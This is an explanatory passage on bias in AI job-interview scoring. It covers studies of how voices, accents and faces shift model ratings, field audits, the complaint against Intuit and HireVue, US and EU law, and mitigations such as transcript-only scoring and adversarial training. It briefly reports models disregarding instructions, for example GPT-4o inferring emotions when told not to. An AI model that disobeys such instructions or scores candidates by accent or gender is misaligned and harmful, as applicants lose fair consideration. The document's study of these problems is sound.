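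A model can therefore miss the enthusiasm in Marijke's voice and still mark her down for her accent. To respond to enthusiasm as an employer wants, the model must detect it, connect it to the job and give it some weight against her words. Her accent can change a close decision by shifting the model's judgement only slightly, even if the model can't identify the accent.

### Adding a face

Automated video interviews record the face as well as the voice, and when a model receives both, one can affect how it judges the other. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) paired the same recordings with portraits of different people. The voices were synthetic and spoke standard American English or standard Seoul Korean. The portraits were AI-generated and showed Korean, white and Black men and women in the same grey shirt. Nine models rated each speaker's fluency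 from 4 (native) to 1 (heavily accented), with and without the portrait.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rated English speech 0.87 points lower with a Korean face than with no face. If it never took off more than one point, it downgraded about 87% of the clips. White and Black faces made almost no difference (+0.02 and +0.04), and no face changed its ratings of Korean speech by more than 0.01. The newer Gemini 3 Flash rated English speech only 0.30 points lower with a Korean face, but 0.26 higher with a white or Black one. It also rated Korean speech 0.27 points lower with a white face.

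A stereotype about who speaks native English can explain these results, but mishearing and acoustic distance from American speech can't, because the sound was the same every time. Replacing the portraits with random visual noise produced different shifts, so the effect did not come just from adding a picture. Three of the smaller models gave the same fluency ratings with and without a face, possibly because they could not make such fine distinctions.

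A perceived accent did not always lead to lower ratings for ability. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of professional expertise rose by about 5 points out of 100 with both Korean and white faces. For service and care jobs, ratings of sincerity and warmth fell most with white faces, by 12.7 points compared with the sound alone, but rose by 3.4 points with Korean faces. If that carried over to real video, Marijke's face could count against her more in a hotel interview than in a law firm interview.

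Faces can also change the words a model recognises. In *You Have a Face for Radio*, Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) paired each of 150 recordings of English speech with photographs of 500 people, using software to move the lips in time with the words. They ran the 75,000 videos through two systems that transcribe speech using both sound and picture. The largest gap was in mWhisper-Flamingo, a specialised audio-visual recogniser, whose word error rate on the same Indian-accented recordings was 4.05 percentage points higher with Indian men's faces than with East Asian men's.

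The choice of face affected Gemini 2.5 Flash less, with a largest gap of 1.2 points in quiet recordings and 2.7 points with background chatter. In quiet recordings, adding video made a bigger difference than which face it showed, raising the error rate for Indian-accented speech from 7.2% with sound alone to an average of 10.8%. Video helped Gemini only when other people were talking in the background, so a candidate recording in a quiet room could get a worse transcript if the software processes the video as well as the sound.

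## Evidence from hiring systems in use: field experiments, audits and complaints

Laboratory tests can show that a voice changes a score, but not how many people miss out on jobs because of it. Measuring that requires records from hiring systems in use, most of which lack the relevant information. American employers, for example, routinely ask applicants for their race and sex but hardly ever record how they sound. The main field studies so far have compared men with women, or racial groups with each other, so they offer little direct evidence on accent or the age of a voice.

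### Software asks, people score

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran an experiment in which AI voice agents interviewed applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, and people judged the applicants. The jobs were with American and European companies. In the August 2025 version of the study, the recruitment firm received 70,884 applications in three months, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and the rest to a group that could choose between the two.

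| Share of all applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still worked there a month later | 5.42% | 4.62% |

Applicants interviewed by AI agents received 12% more offers than those interviewed by people, or about one more per hundred applicants. Jabarian and Henkel's September 2026 revision reports the same gain and no drop in the productivity of the people hired. The AI agents covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 interview topics, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, so recruiters probably had better material to judge. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

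The experiment can't show whether software scores voices fairly, because people did all the judging. Random assignment changed only who asked the questions. Recruiters who disliked an accent could give its speakers lower scores in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal this.

The applicants' voices may not have varied much either. Most applicants were between 20 and 30, and all were applying in the Philippines. According to the study, foreign companies hire there partly because the Philippine accent is close to a typical American one.

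The study's clearest result on gender is that, among applicants who answered a survey, 3.30% of those interviewed by AI felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and their answers don't show whether anyone was turned down unfairly, because applicants can't tell how a recruiter later scored the recording.

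After an AI interview, recruiters also gave less weight to the interview score and somewhat more to a written English test. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 7 percentage points after an AI interview, compared with 10 points when recruiters had conducted the interview themselves. A written test can't penalise an accent, so this shift could slightly reduce the effect of a candidate's voice on hiring decisions, although the experiment wasn't designed to measure that.

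Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and on average they scored lower on the written English test than those who picked a person. They may have felt less judged by a machine, but convenience may explain the choice just as well, because the AI could call them at any time.

### The same interviews scored by software and by people

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment in which software scored job interviews, described in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States (programmer, web designer and content creator) and received 3,296 applications. Applicants who completed a recorded interview answered five standard questions by audio or video. A commercial tool transcribed the answers and scored the text from 0 to 5, using a model trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. The study doesn't name the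 vendor, but the description fits HireVue, whose scoring now also ignores the voice.

Four professional evaluators scored the same interviews against the same criteria, but they listened to or watched the recordings. Of the 1,019 people who received both kinds of score, 41% were women and 32% belonged to minorities underrepresented in the technology industry, mostly Black and Hispanic people. The gaps in the table are in standard deviations.

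| | Software, reading transcripts | People, hearing the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score compared with men's | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| Minority candidates' average compared with others' | +0.19 | −0.14 |
| Women in the top quarter | 51.9% | 37.1% |
| Minority candidates in the top quarter | 37.4% | 30.3% |

The results are consistent with the voices having lowered the women's and minority candidates' scores, and with the experiments in which listeners marked down accents. However, the evaluators also saw many of the candidates' faces, and they may have valued different things in an answer than the experts whose ratings trained the software. Four more evaluators reading only the transcripts would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

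The software's results also show that a transcript-based score can have an adverse impact of its own. Men were 59% of the candidates but only 48.1% of the software's top quarter. An employer that invited that quarter would select men at about 0.64 times the rate of women, well below the 0.8 warning line. With this many candidates, chance is an unlikely explanation. The evaluators' list favoured men, but by less, with women selected at about 0.85 times the rate of men.

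Those ratios don't show whether the software or the human scores were fairer, so Avery and colleagues checked the candidates' LinkedIn profiles a year later. About 44% had found a new job or role. A software score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of having done so, compared with 3.9 points for a human score. When the researchers put both scores into one model, the association was 6.8 points for the software score and 0.9 for the human score, though the difference between the two was only marginally significant. The scores predicted new jobs about equally well for men and women and across racial groups, so the researchers found no measurement bias with this check.

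This check is weak, because getting a new job isn't the same as doing it well, and the software's score explained only about 2% of the variation. It may also be circular. The vendor's customers include most of the hundred largest American companies, so the same software may have scored some of these people again when they applied elsewhere. If so, a high score would help cause the success it seems to predict.

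Some applicants never reached the scoring stage. About 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% for a live video call and 85% for applicants who only had to confirm their interest. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. Another 25 people finished it but got no software score because their answers were too short. An audit of scores alone would miss all these people, as well as candidates whose transcripts failed.

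In this experiment, a transcript-based tool rated minority candidates higher than people did, which at least fits Hickman and colleagues' finding that unequal transcription errors hardly changed scores in mock interviews. But the experiment's main comparisons are by gender and race. An average for Hispanic candidates mixes native English speakers with people who learned English as adults, so it could hide a penalty for the second group.

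### People who review the software's recommendations

Employers often leave the final decision to a person, and vendors present this as a safeguard. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied such a system in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the four authors work. An AI agent interviewed candidates for junior technical jobs for 30 to 40 minutes. A language model then rated each skill from the transcript and a short coding task, and recruiters saw the ratings in a report.

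In the first of two experiments, 1,108 candidates completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting reports. The hiring managers who held the final interviews didn't know which recruiter had picked each candidate. They passed 46% of the candidates picked with the report and 29% of those picked without it. The second experiment, in a regular hiring process with 34,493 applicants, found a similar gap of 20 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

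The reports apparently helped recruiters find stronger candidates overall. But the main comparison is between recruiters with and without the report, not between groups of candidates, so it would not show whether the reports were wrong more often about some voices. An independent expert scored 60 of the recorded interviews and agreed with the software on 96.1% of the judgements about whether a candidate had shown any skill. This suggests that the recogniser did not often garble the names of programming tools.

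The report included a link to the video and the full transcript, but recruiters typically reviewed the software's conclusions instead, so they would have had little chance to notice that "sixty" had become "six".

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people correct a biased recommendation. In 1,526 scenarios, 528 people chose between candidates for 16 kinds of job. The candidates' names and memberships signalled whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers kept the quality of the CVs comparable. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one group.

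Without AI, or with an AI that favoured no group, participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, they chose its candidates up to 90% of the time. The AI influenced some participants even when they thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who defied the stereotype for the job.

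This was a simulation with CVs, and a real recruiter has more to lose from a bad choice. But racial bias in a list of names should be easier to spot than accent bias in a list of scores. If Marijke's score were 3.4 and a native speaker's 3.8, a recruiter who never played the recordings would have no reason to suspect that accent had affected the scores. The participants chose fairly without AI, so a human reviewer can be unbiased alone and biased with the software. Testing the two separately would miss the problem.

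### How totals hide a shortfall

An audit of the vendor pymetrics shows why it matters which decisions an auditor combines. The software scores how applicants play online games that involve no speech, but employers use these scores as they use interview scores. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of nearly 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

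Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the usual test, as pymetrics' own researchers had reported. As Fortune (2026) explains, the auditors accept the company's arithmetic but object to pooling the positions.

To see what pooling can do, suppose one vendor scores interviews for a hotel and a software company, and 100 native speakers and 100 Dutch speakers apply to each.

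| Employer | Native speakers accepted | Dutch speakers accepted | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 50% | 30% | 0.60, against Dutch speakers |
| Software company | 40% | 60% | 0.67, against native speakers |
| Both together | 45% | 45% | 1.00 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise a ratio of 1.00, but that figure would not describe the hotel job Marijke applied for. This is why American guidelines call for assessing each job separately.

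Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested every position with enough data. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For two groups with selection rates *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> and sizes *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub>, the test calculates

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

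where *p̂* is the selection rate of both groups combined. The gap counts as significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction. Small groups make this hard to reach. If an employer accepts 100 of 200 native speakers and 2 of 10 Dutch speakers, the ratio is only 0.4, yet *z* is about 1.85 and the test finds nothing.

Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 failed both parts of the test. After a correction for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests, 82 positions (10.62%) still failed. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications by Black applicants. Some news reports wrongly give the 10.62% as a share of all 1,746 positions. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions failed after the correction. The true numbers may be higher, since about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and the audit skipped positions with too few who did.

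Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it, and its games include no questions about race. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), one of the researchers gives the example of a balloon-popping game that measures appetite for risk, and notes that risk looks different to someone living at the poverty line. How someone plays can carry information about their group into a score, much as the pitch or pace of their voice can. The audit shows adverse impact, but not whether the scores predicted job performance equally well for each group, so measurement bias remains an open question.

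It also shows that rejections from one vendor's software cluster on the same people. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the four decisions were unrelated, the figure would be about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections did look unrelated.

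Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, which helps to explain the clustering. People keep the same voice for longer than that, and a single vendor can serve many employers. Bommasani and colleagues report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms in 2023.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

D.K. is a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed a complaint on her behalf with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). They accused HireVue and her employer, the tax software company Intuit, of disability and race discrimination.

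According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*, D.K. had worked for Intuit every tax season since late 2019, earned a bonus each year, and spent three seasons leading support for a team of about 400. Her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion to seasonal manager in 2024. The application included a recorded HireVue interview with about a dozen questions.

D.K. asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit answered that she could turn on subtitles in the HireVue software. According to the complaint, that option was missing when she started, and she relied on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August. The next month she received an email advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening", which she described as offensive in an account for the ACLU of Oklahoma.

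The complaint also alleges that HireVue's software probably transcribed her speech badly and scored her lower as a result. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit had not used an AI-based HireVue assessment. Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

The allegation that software scored the interview rests on inference. D.K. believed that HireVue's software had written the feedback because of the return address and the generic wording. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a page by one of her legal teams, describes the feedback as an email from Intuit. The complaint cites Zhao and colleagues' study of deaf speakers, which didn't test Rev.ai, the recogniser that HireVue uses. The study makes a bad transcript plausible but can't show that there was one. HireVue's and Intuit's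 records should show whether software scored the interview.

The complaint also alleges that a different product, Intuit's own monitoring software, had earlier misheard D.K. on customer calls and reported that she was departing from her script, after which Intuit moved her to text chats. If true, this would show that Intuit knew such software could fail on her voice, but not what happened in the interview.

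Even if HireVue is right that no AI scored her, the claim about captions would be unaffected, because it concerns whether she could understand the questions. A person could also have marked her down for how she spoke. There seems to have been no public ruling or settlement by early December 2026, but agencies generally handle such complaints confidentially, so this is little evidence about their merits.

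### American law on scores and accents

D.K.'s case shows how disability law differs from the rules on adverse impact. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection tests that screen out people with disabilities, or tend to, unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. A test must also measure the applicant's skills rather than the effects of a hearing or speech impairment, unless hearing or speaking is the skill being tested. Employers must provide reasonable accommodations. An applicant can win on these grounds without statistics for a whole group, which helps deaf candidates because there are usually few of them.

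Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law on hiring discrimination by race, sex and national origin. If an applicant shows that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group, the employer must prove that the method is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by identifying an effective alternative with less impact that the employer refused to adopt. The ratio of 0.8 is a guideline for judging adverse impact, so a value on either side of it doesn't settle whether there was illegal discrimination.

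Marijke would struggle with the first step in the United States, because a hotel chain is unlikely to know how many of its applicants had Dutch accents. New York City's law on automated hiring tools wouldn't provide that information, because it requires yearly bias audits by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by accent, age or disability. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance lets auditors use a vendor's data from several employers without addressing the difference between pooled results and results for a single position. Many employers also decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover them.

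A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing the rules on adverse impact, and the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI. The statutes haven't changed, and employers remain liable for tools they buy from vendors, as a law firm quoted by HR Dive points out.

An employer can reject someone because of an accent only if it interferes materially with the work. In the leading case, *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu*, a man from the Philippines came first of 721 people in a written test for a clerk's job at the motor vehicle office, but the city turned him down after an interview because of his accent. A federal appeals court ruled for the city in 1989 because clerks spent much of the day answering the public's questions. It also told courts to examine employers' claims about accents closely, since employers can easily use them to hide discrimination.

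By that standard, a hotel could reject Marijke if guests really couldn't understand her on the phone, but a low "communication" score from software would alone be poor evidence of this.

Age claims are harder to win. The federal age discrimination law protects people aged 40 and over, but an employer can defend a method that disadvantages older applicants by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier for employers to prove than business necessity, and a company might argue that speaking pace is such a factor. Two federal appeals courts have also ruled that only employees, not job applicants, can bring claims about a method's unintended effect on older people.

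### Voiceprints and the EU's rules

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect a voiceprint, meaning measurements of a voice that can identify a person. Victims can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. Ordinary recordings and transcripts aren't voiceprints, but it is less clear whether the law covers software that extracts pitch and other features to score a candidate. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal judge let a claim proceed over an automated drive-through system that allegedly analysed customers' voices for traits such as age and accent, ruling only that the claim was plausible.

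These rules protect privacy, but they would allow a biased score if the candidate had signed the form. Another Illinois law requires employers to notify candidates and get their consent before AI analyses a recorded video interview.

Since 2000, an EU directive has barred hiring methods that put people at a disadvantage because of age or disability, unless the method is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive gives applicants the same protection as employees. A Dutch court could therefore ask whether scoring Marijke's speaking pace is a sensible way to find good telephone staff.

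The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job candidates. It covers inferences from biometric data such as the voice. Software may detect that a candidate raised her voice, but it may not infer from this that she is angry, or infer from a lively tone that she is enthusiastic. Inferring enthusiasm from a transcript falls outside the ban because text isn't biometric data. A model that lowers a score because of an accent, without inferring any emotion, doesn't violate the ban either.

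The Act also classes software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. Its developers will have to examine their training data for bias, keep records and test accuracy, and employers will have to tell candidates that they use it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring software, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

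Employers will also have to assign competent people to oversee the software, with the power to override it. The Act requires developers to design the system so that these people can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness alone may not prevent over-reliance, because some participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed biased recommendations that they already thought were poor.

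## Ways to reduce the effect, and how well they have tested

Human reviewers may follow a biased score even when they doubt it, so it is safer to address voice bias before anyone sees a score. A vendor can withhold the voice from the scoring model, alter it, or train the model not to rely on it, and an employer can test the finished tool before using it. Only withholding the voice has much evidence from interviews.

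### Withholding the audio

He and colleagues base their case for transcripts on the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that dates to at least 1975. Under this rule, each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. A PDF reader, for example, should not be able to turn on the microphone.

For speech, He and colleagues turn the rule into two questions. The first is whether the task needs anything beyond the words. If it doesn't, the language model should get only a transcript. If it does, the developer should ask which features of the sound it needs. An app that teaches pronunciation has to analyse how a learner forms each sound, but it doesn't need her age or identity. Current audio language models get the whole recording either way.

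A transcript removes a candidate's pitch and pace, whatever the model has learned. Training models to refuse improper requests is simpler than transcribing speech and works for images as well as sound, but it suits hiring badly. An accent can lower a candidate's score without anyone asking the model to judge it, so there is no improper request to refuse. He et al. accept that robust training could reduce the risks, but point out that users can easily get around current safeguards.

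Scoring transcripts without the audio seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In Booth and colleagues' mock interviews, adding voice and face to the words improved accuracy by only 0.01. In Avery and colleagues' field experiment, software that scored transcripts gave women and minority candidates higher scores than evaluators who heard the recordings did, although the experiment did not separate the effect of voice from other possible causes.

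One objection to scoring transcripts is that they contain recognition errors. Hickman and colleagues found that these errors barely affected scores, but they did not test deaf candidates, for whom error rates can exceed 50%. An employer could let candidates correct the transcript before the software scores it, then check the corrections against the recording to make sure nobody has improved an answer. This remedy seems to be untested.

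A transcript also keeps wording that differs between groups, as the gap between Indian and British candidates in *Invisible Filters* showed. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, seven language models gave confident answers an average score of 3.28 out of 5 and hedged versions of the same answers 2.61. The hedged scores were about 20% lower. The researchers report 25.6% because they divided the gap by the lower score.

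The effect on women as a group is probably much smaller. In one study of job interviews, women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men 20.3, a difference of fewer than three hedges in a 1,500-word interview. The penalty would fall mainly on people of either sex who hedge constantly.

The third objection is that some employers need to know how a candidate sounds. Marijke's hotel could still score her answers from a transcript and have listeners judge separately how well they understood her. Those listeners could be prejudiced too, but a question about understanding gives them less room for it than a question about whether to hire her.

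### Altering the voice before scoring

Accent conversion software generates a new version of a recording with different pronunciation, usually American, that is meant to keep the words and the speaker's voice. Bai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CosyAccent*, trained such a system on pairs of recordings. Each pair had a real recording of a native speaker and a synthetic copy of the same sentence in the same voice with a foreign accent. The system learned to turn the accented copy into the native speaker's recording.

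The accent conversion system was then tested on real speakers with six accents. On a scale from 0 to 100, 24 listeners rated the strength of the accents at about 50 before conversion and 31 afterwards. The word error rate of a speech recogniser trained only on native speech fell from 15.9% to 13.0%. The table gives the error rates by accent, alongside those of TokAN, an earlier system.

| Accent | Original recording | After CosyAccent | After TokAN |
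|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 11.8% | 7.6% | 18.5% |
| Korean | 13.8% | 10.2% | 13.8% |
| Arabic | 15.1% | 14.0% | 17.3% |
| Spanish | 15.8% | 13.2% | 16.7% |
| Chinese | 20.8% | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| Vietnamese | 31.4% | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Conversion can therefore leave some speakers worse off. *Accent Normalization Using Self-Supervised Discrete Tokens with Non-Parallel Data* (2025), which introduced TokAN, attributes the system's trouble with Hindi accents to consonants pronounced with the tongue curled back, which its inventory of sounds captures poorly. CosyAccent helped every group, but it still left Vietnamese speakers with more than three times the error rate of Hindi speakers.

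The system that reduces an accent most may not be the one that best preserves the words. *AccentCanvas* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems for dubbing films. The paper's own system came closest to the requested American accent, but the speech recogniser got 16.9% of its words wrong, compared with 10.9% for CosyAccent. The system that best preserved the speaker's voice had an error rate of 29.2%. The paper's comparison doesn't include error rates for the original recordings, so we can't tell which systems made the speech easier to recognise.

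There is less evidence on commercial products. Language Log's *A new voice morphing application* reports finding no credible independent evaluation of Sanas, which sells accent conversion to call centres, and warns against judging such software by its demonstrations. No published study seems to have tested whether accent conversion narrows a gap in interview scores.

Accent conversion has no obvious place in an interview tool. An employer that cares only about the words can use a transcript, which removes the sound of the accent completely. If the employer wants to score delivery, it would be scoring speech whose rhythm the software had partly changed. When Bai and colleagues made their system keep the original length of each recording, listeners rated the accent as stronger, at 35 instead of 31, so part of the improvement came from changing the speaker's pace.

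Changing the pitch has similar problems. Holtermann and colleagues nearly eliminated a gap in gender stereotypes by lowering high voices, but did not measure the effect on the models' other abilities. Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, shifted recordings to a common pitch of 144 hertz. Three models then scored 4 to 6 percentage points lower on a general test of audio understanding. One of them, Qwen3-Omni, still identified the speaker's gender 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

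Supporters of accent conversion say it gives people an equal chance. In UC Today's *You Can Change Your Agent’s Accents Using AI, but Should You?*, the head of Krisp, which sells the technology, says the problem is often how customers perceive call-centre workers, not how the workers speak. Holtermann and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that people can't easily change their voices and shouldn't be responsible for doing so.

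If candidates have to convert their own accents, those who can't afford the software or don't want to sound American are at a disadvantage, and their accents may stand out more once others have converted theirs. If the vendor converts every recording, including those of native speakers, candidates don't have to do anything. But the vendor would still have to tell them about the conversion, and a recruiter who played the converted copy wouldn't hear the voice the candidate would use at work.

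### Changing the model

Broader training data is the most obvious fix, but it mainly addresses mishearing. Even on mishearing, Metzger and colleagues found that newer speech recognisers have mostly not closed the accent gap. The models in the University of Washington study transcribed accented speakers accurately but still gave them lower scores, so more accented recordings might not have helped.

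Al Ali and colleagues tried to make models unable to detect gender. They attached a small classifier to the audio encoder, the part of the model that turns sound into numbers, and trained it to guess the speaker's gender from those numbers. The classifier learned to guess better, while the encoder received the opposite correction and learned to make guessing harder. The encoder also practised ordinary tasks such as transcription, so that it wouldn't lose its other abilities. If *θ* stands for the encoder's settings, each training step changes them by

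$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\left(\gamma\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{tasks}}}{\partial \theta} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

where the two losses measure errors on the ordinary tasks and on guessing gender, *η* sets the size of the step, and *γ* and *α* set the weight of each goal. The minus sign before *α* pushes the encoder towards more errors about gender.

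The table shows the results before and after this training. As before, an odds ratio of 1 means no stereotyping.

| Model | Gender identified correctly | Stereotyping (odds ratio) | General audio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5% → 46.0% | 1.49 → 1.11 | 42.1% → 46.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9% → 54.5% | 1.27 → 1.11 | 75.0% → 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 96.4% → 50.8% | 1.28 → 1.20 | 75.3% → 73.5% |

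Stereotyping fell in all three models with little loss of their other abilities, and training took about two hours on 4,000 examples. But not all the models had lost the information about the speaker's gender. Nemotron gave no gender for 37% of the recordings and was right on 81% of the rest. Qwen3-Omni scored near chance because it labelled 95.5% of the speakers female.

The training also changed how the models described both men and women. Nemotron originally chose the stereotypically feminine word for 48% of men's voices and 54% of women's. After the training, those shares rose to 58% and 62%. The gap narrowed, but a hotel that had set its pass mark using the old model would need to set it again.

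Because some applications need to recognise gender, Al Ali and colleagues also trained a copy of each original model to match the gender-blind version's answers only on questions that invite stereotypes, such as what the speaker is doing in a kindergarten. This largely failed. Of the versions saved during training, 86% for Qwen3-Omni and 84% for Nemotron were more biased than the original. The best versions improved the odds ratio only from 1.27 to 1.25 and from 1.28 to 1.23. The researchers chose each of these from up to 80 versions by its result on the bias test, so even those gains may be due to chance.

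The researchers blame the training data, a large public collection of questions and answers about recordings. One answer in it describes a woman's voice as having "a nurturing and gentle tone" that may make her message seem less authoritative. A company that adds more speech data to reduce bias could easily add examples like this.

These experiments covered only gender, and none involved a hiring decision. The method could in principle remove information about age or accent, but accent is probably harder because the encoder needs much of the same consonant and vowel detail to recognise the words.

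Telling a model to ignore the voice is easy, but no published study seems to have tested this in interview scoring. Tests of other instructions have been discouraging. GPT-4o often broke an instruction not to infer emotions, and live voice systems mostly ignored a caller's tone in one of two scenarios even when told to consider it. In the text-only benchmark of hedged answers, three debiasing methods reduced the penalty for hedging in some models, but other models remained biased or became more biased.

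Asking an audio language model for separate content and delivery scores doesn't solve the problem either, since the Washington models gave some accents lower content scores for the same words. A stricter design, based on the principle of least privilege, has one model score content from the transcript alone and a second system assess delivery only for jobs that need it. Accent could then affect the content score only through transcription errors, but the delivery score would still need to be tested for bias.

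### Testing before use

An audit can show whether any of these remedies worked in a particular product, but only if it uses the employer's own questions, prompt, pass mark and model version, because bias on one task is a poor guide to bias on another. In Lin and colleagues' smaller collection of recordings, Audio Flamingo 3 had an accent-bias score of 0.56 when reviewing job candidates and 8.55 when profiling shoppers.

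To find out how its tool scores Dutch speakers, Marijke's hotel chain could recruit 80 people, ten for each combination of Dutch or native accent, younger or older voice, and man or woman. Each would read the same 12 answers in the same room with the same microphone. The answers should range from poor to excellent, with several close to the pass mark. If the tool normally receives a CV too, the audit should include the same one for every voice.

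The hotel would submit each of the 960 recordings several times in fresh sessions and average the results. With ten voices per group, it could check how much scores vary between people of the same accent, age and gender. If speakers' average scores typically differ by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, comparing all 40 Dutch speakers with all 40 native speakers would probably detect a gap of 0.2 points. Comparing ten older Dutch women with ten older native women would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.4 points. An employer worried about one combination of traits therefore needs more speakers with that combination.

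Synthetic voices can add more accents cheaply, but people should check them first. In Yang and colleagues' Mandarin experiment, voice-similarity software detected no extra loss of similarity in clones of accented speakers after allowing for variation among each person's own recordings, but listeners noticed a difference. An automatic check could therefore approve clones that have lost part of the accent.

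For each job, the report should give selection rates and adverse impact ratios at the real pass mark for each accent, age group and gender, and for their combinations. It should count a recording as a rejection if the software failed to score it. It should also allow for the number of comparisons, because even if there is no bias, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Lin and colleagues adjusted their significance tests for all 60 combinations of model and task.

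Pooling results across jobs can hide bias, as the pymetrics audit showed. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports from the same audit that about 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if the software had recommended them at the same rate as the most-selected group for each position. A count like this shows the scale of a problem better than a ratio does.

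The audit should continue once the tool is in use, because real candidates don't read scripts and vendors update their models. The hotel could ask applicants for their first language in an optional question, separate from the application, and compare selection rates between language groups for each job. Later it could check whether scores predict guests' satisfaction equally well for Dutch and native speakers.

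If the audit finds a gap in a transcript-based tool, the hotel can have the tool score careful human transcripts to see whether the speech recogniser caused the gap. If the tool is an audio language model, the hotel can have it score automatic transcripts of the same recordings. If that closes the gap, the simplest fix is to give the model only the transcripts.
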